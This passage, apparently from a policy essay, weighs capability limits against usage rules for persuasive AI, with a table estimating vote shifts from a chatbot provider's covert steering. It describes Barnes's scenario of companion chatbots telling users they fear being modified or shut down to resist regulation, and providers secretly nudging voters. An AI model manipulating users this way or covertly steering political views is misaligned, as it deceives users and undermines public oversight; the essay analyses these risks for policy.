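But her essay also gives a good reason to act before misuse occurs. She thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which whoever controlled very persuasive systems could turn any effort to certify truthful AI to their own advantage. A rule on use depends on the public being able to recognise misuse and vote to punish it. If persuasion became strong enough to prevent that, the rule would come too late.

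Researchers have measured nothing close to such power. Most of AI's measured effect fades within months, and Barnes herself thought the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Supporters of limits can answer that the experiments tested the wrong kind of relationship. Barnes was also thinking of a companion chatbot that someone talks to for months and that influences them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and no experiment has tested one. Together, these points favour a release threshold well above today's measured effects, with tests that last months instead of minutes.

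Another argument is that nobody can recall a released model. A company can close a scammer's account, but it can't delete downloaded copies of a model. Burtell and Woodside extend the point to theft, noting that a thief can copy a stolen model across the internet but can't copy stolen uranium or centrifuges. Opponents reply that persuasive small models are already public, so a limit on future releases would protect people only from the additional ability of newer models. That protection could still be worth having if newer models are much more persuasive, but training small models to persuade narrows the gap.

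Capability limits also cover misuses that nobody has listed. The skill that wins over voters also helps fraudsters, but a rule on political advertising does nothing about fraud. Burtell and Woodside give the example of "puffery", such as the claim that a product is the best ever. American regulators ignore it, presumably because buyers recognise the exaggeration, but a customer might believe the same claim from a personal AI assistant. Rules written for one kind of persuader can miss another, while a capability limit makes a model less persuasive in every role. The drawback is that this includes useful roles, such as persuading someone to see a doctor.

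The most convincing argument for capability limits is that AI companies could use persuasive AI for their own ends. A usage policy governs what customers may do, and a company is unlikely to enforce it against itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every customer had equal access. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies fight an unwelcome regulation by having companion chatbots tell users they are afraid of being modified or shut down. But a company also administers its own capability limit, as Google does, so whether an outsider can enforce the limit matters more against this danger than what kind of limit it is.

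### The case against capability limits

A limit on AI capability binds only the people who obey it. Burtell and Woodside warn that if commercial companies lose access to persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift to states or criminals. A national ban would not stop foreign propaganda, and they doubt governments would trust one another to hold the technology under an international agreement. A complete ban would also be hard to define, because almost anything can persuade. Their example is Thailand's government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad to improve people's opinion of the country.

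Supporters of capability limits have two good answers. First, many fraudsters buy tools instead of building them, so having to train their own model would stop some and delay others, though one person could train a model and sell access. The second and better answer is that companies that obey the law have most of the large audiences, so a limit that bound only those companies would still apply where persuasion is cheapest.

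Opponents also argue that the ability to persuade is largely the ability to explain. A good tutor finds the example that makes a student accept a theorem, and a good salesman finds the one that makes a customer want a car. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, as when someone selects facts to support a case. A developer that trained its model to be bad at persuading people could easily make it a worse teacher.

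Barnes described the same overlap for developers. A company can train a persuasive model by asking people whether they were persuaded, but training one that explains correctly requires experts to check the explanations, which costs more. A company that measures only satisfaction may therefore get a persuasive model when it wanted one that explains correctly. This is a reason to spend more on checking, which doesn't require making models worse at arguing. The results of accuracy instructions support that approach.

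Another objection to capability limits is that attention is scarce. If almost everyone ignores a campaign's texts, making the AI half as persuasive only shrinks an already small effect, while a cap on texts reduces the volume that bothers people. Supporters of capability limits can accept this for campaigns and still point to chatbots, which people open every day. Opponents can answer that most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics.

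Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, oppose making limits on capability the main defence against any AI risk. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The three expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, now the most neglected. They think the AI industry's chief executives and some of its harshest critics both tend to overlook the human and organisational bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

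Their article announces a research organisation and doesn't discuss persuasion, but its argument fits much of the evidence. Attention is a bottleneck of the kind they describe. Resilience here would include warnings before people talk to an AI, corrections within hours instead of a day, and agencies that can sort large numbers of comments. These measures work against any persuader, including one with a stolen model.

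Resilience measures work less well when outsiders can't see the persuasion. A newspaper can't correct a private conversation, and a general warning left half of the effect in place. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out limits on AI companies, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Someone who wants resilience everywhere else could still want auditors inside a company whose chatbot talks to millions of voters.

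### When does the provider matter more than its customers?

Suppose a fifth of voters use the same chatbot and its provider secretly steers them towards a candidate. If the chatbot wins over one user in 100, the candidate gains 0.2 points of support (0.20 × 1). In a two-way race the candidate's lead grows by 0.4 points, because the opponent loses the same 0.2 points. The table shows the gain in support for different levels of reach and effect.

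| Share of voters reached | 1 in 100 persuaded | 1 in 20 persuaded | 1 in 5 persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.25 points | 1 point |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 10 points |

The left-hand column is close to the estimated effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income, and the right-hand column is close to the immediate effect of one open conversation. Before any of the effects fade, a provider that covertly reaches a fifth of voters therefore gains as much as a campaign whose chatbot has an open conversation with 1% of them.

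A campaign that texts voters does worse than that. Reply rates vary, but even at 1.7%, about twice the rate in Wisconsin, a campaign that texted every voter and persuaded one in 20 of those who replied would gain only 0.085 points. The provider would gain more if it persuaded more than one user in about 235. If it persuaded one in 100, the campaign would need full conversations with 4% of voters to match it.

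If two campaigns text the same voters with equally good chatbots, their gains roughly cancel, but a provider faces no opposing persuader inside its own chatbot. Limiting the provider therefore matters more when one chatbot is very popular and campaigns are evenly matched, while limiting customers matters more when one campaign can draw many more people into conversation than its opponent can.

Making the AI half as persuasive would halve every figure in the table, for honest and dishonest persuaders alike. A cap on unsolicited messages would reduce only the campaigns' reach, and an audit would affect only the provider's secret steering. These narrower limits can therefore target whichever danger is larger.

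Which danger is larger depends on how much AI persuasion shifts political views, and nobody knows that well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* estimates an effect of one point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. If the chatbot reached a fifth of voters, the overall result could range from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.7. The effect would probably be smaller in a presidential race.

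A similar experiment would need about 37,000 people, compared with the 2,566 in this analysis, to reliably distinguish a one-point effect from zero. An independent team would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with a popular chatbot could do it easily. A regulator could require the company to let outside researchers run the test on consenting users.
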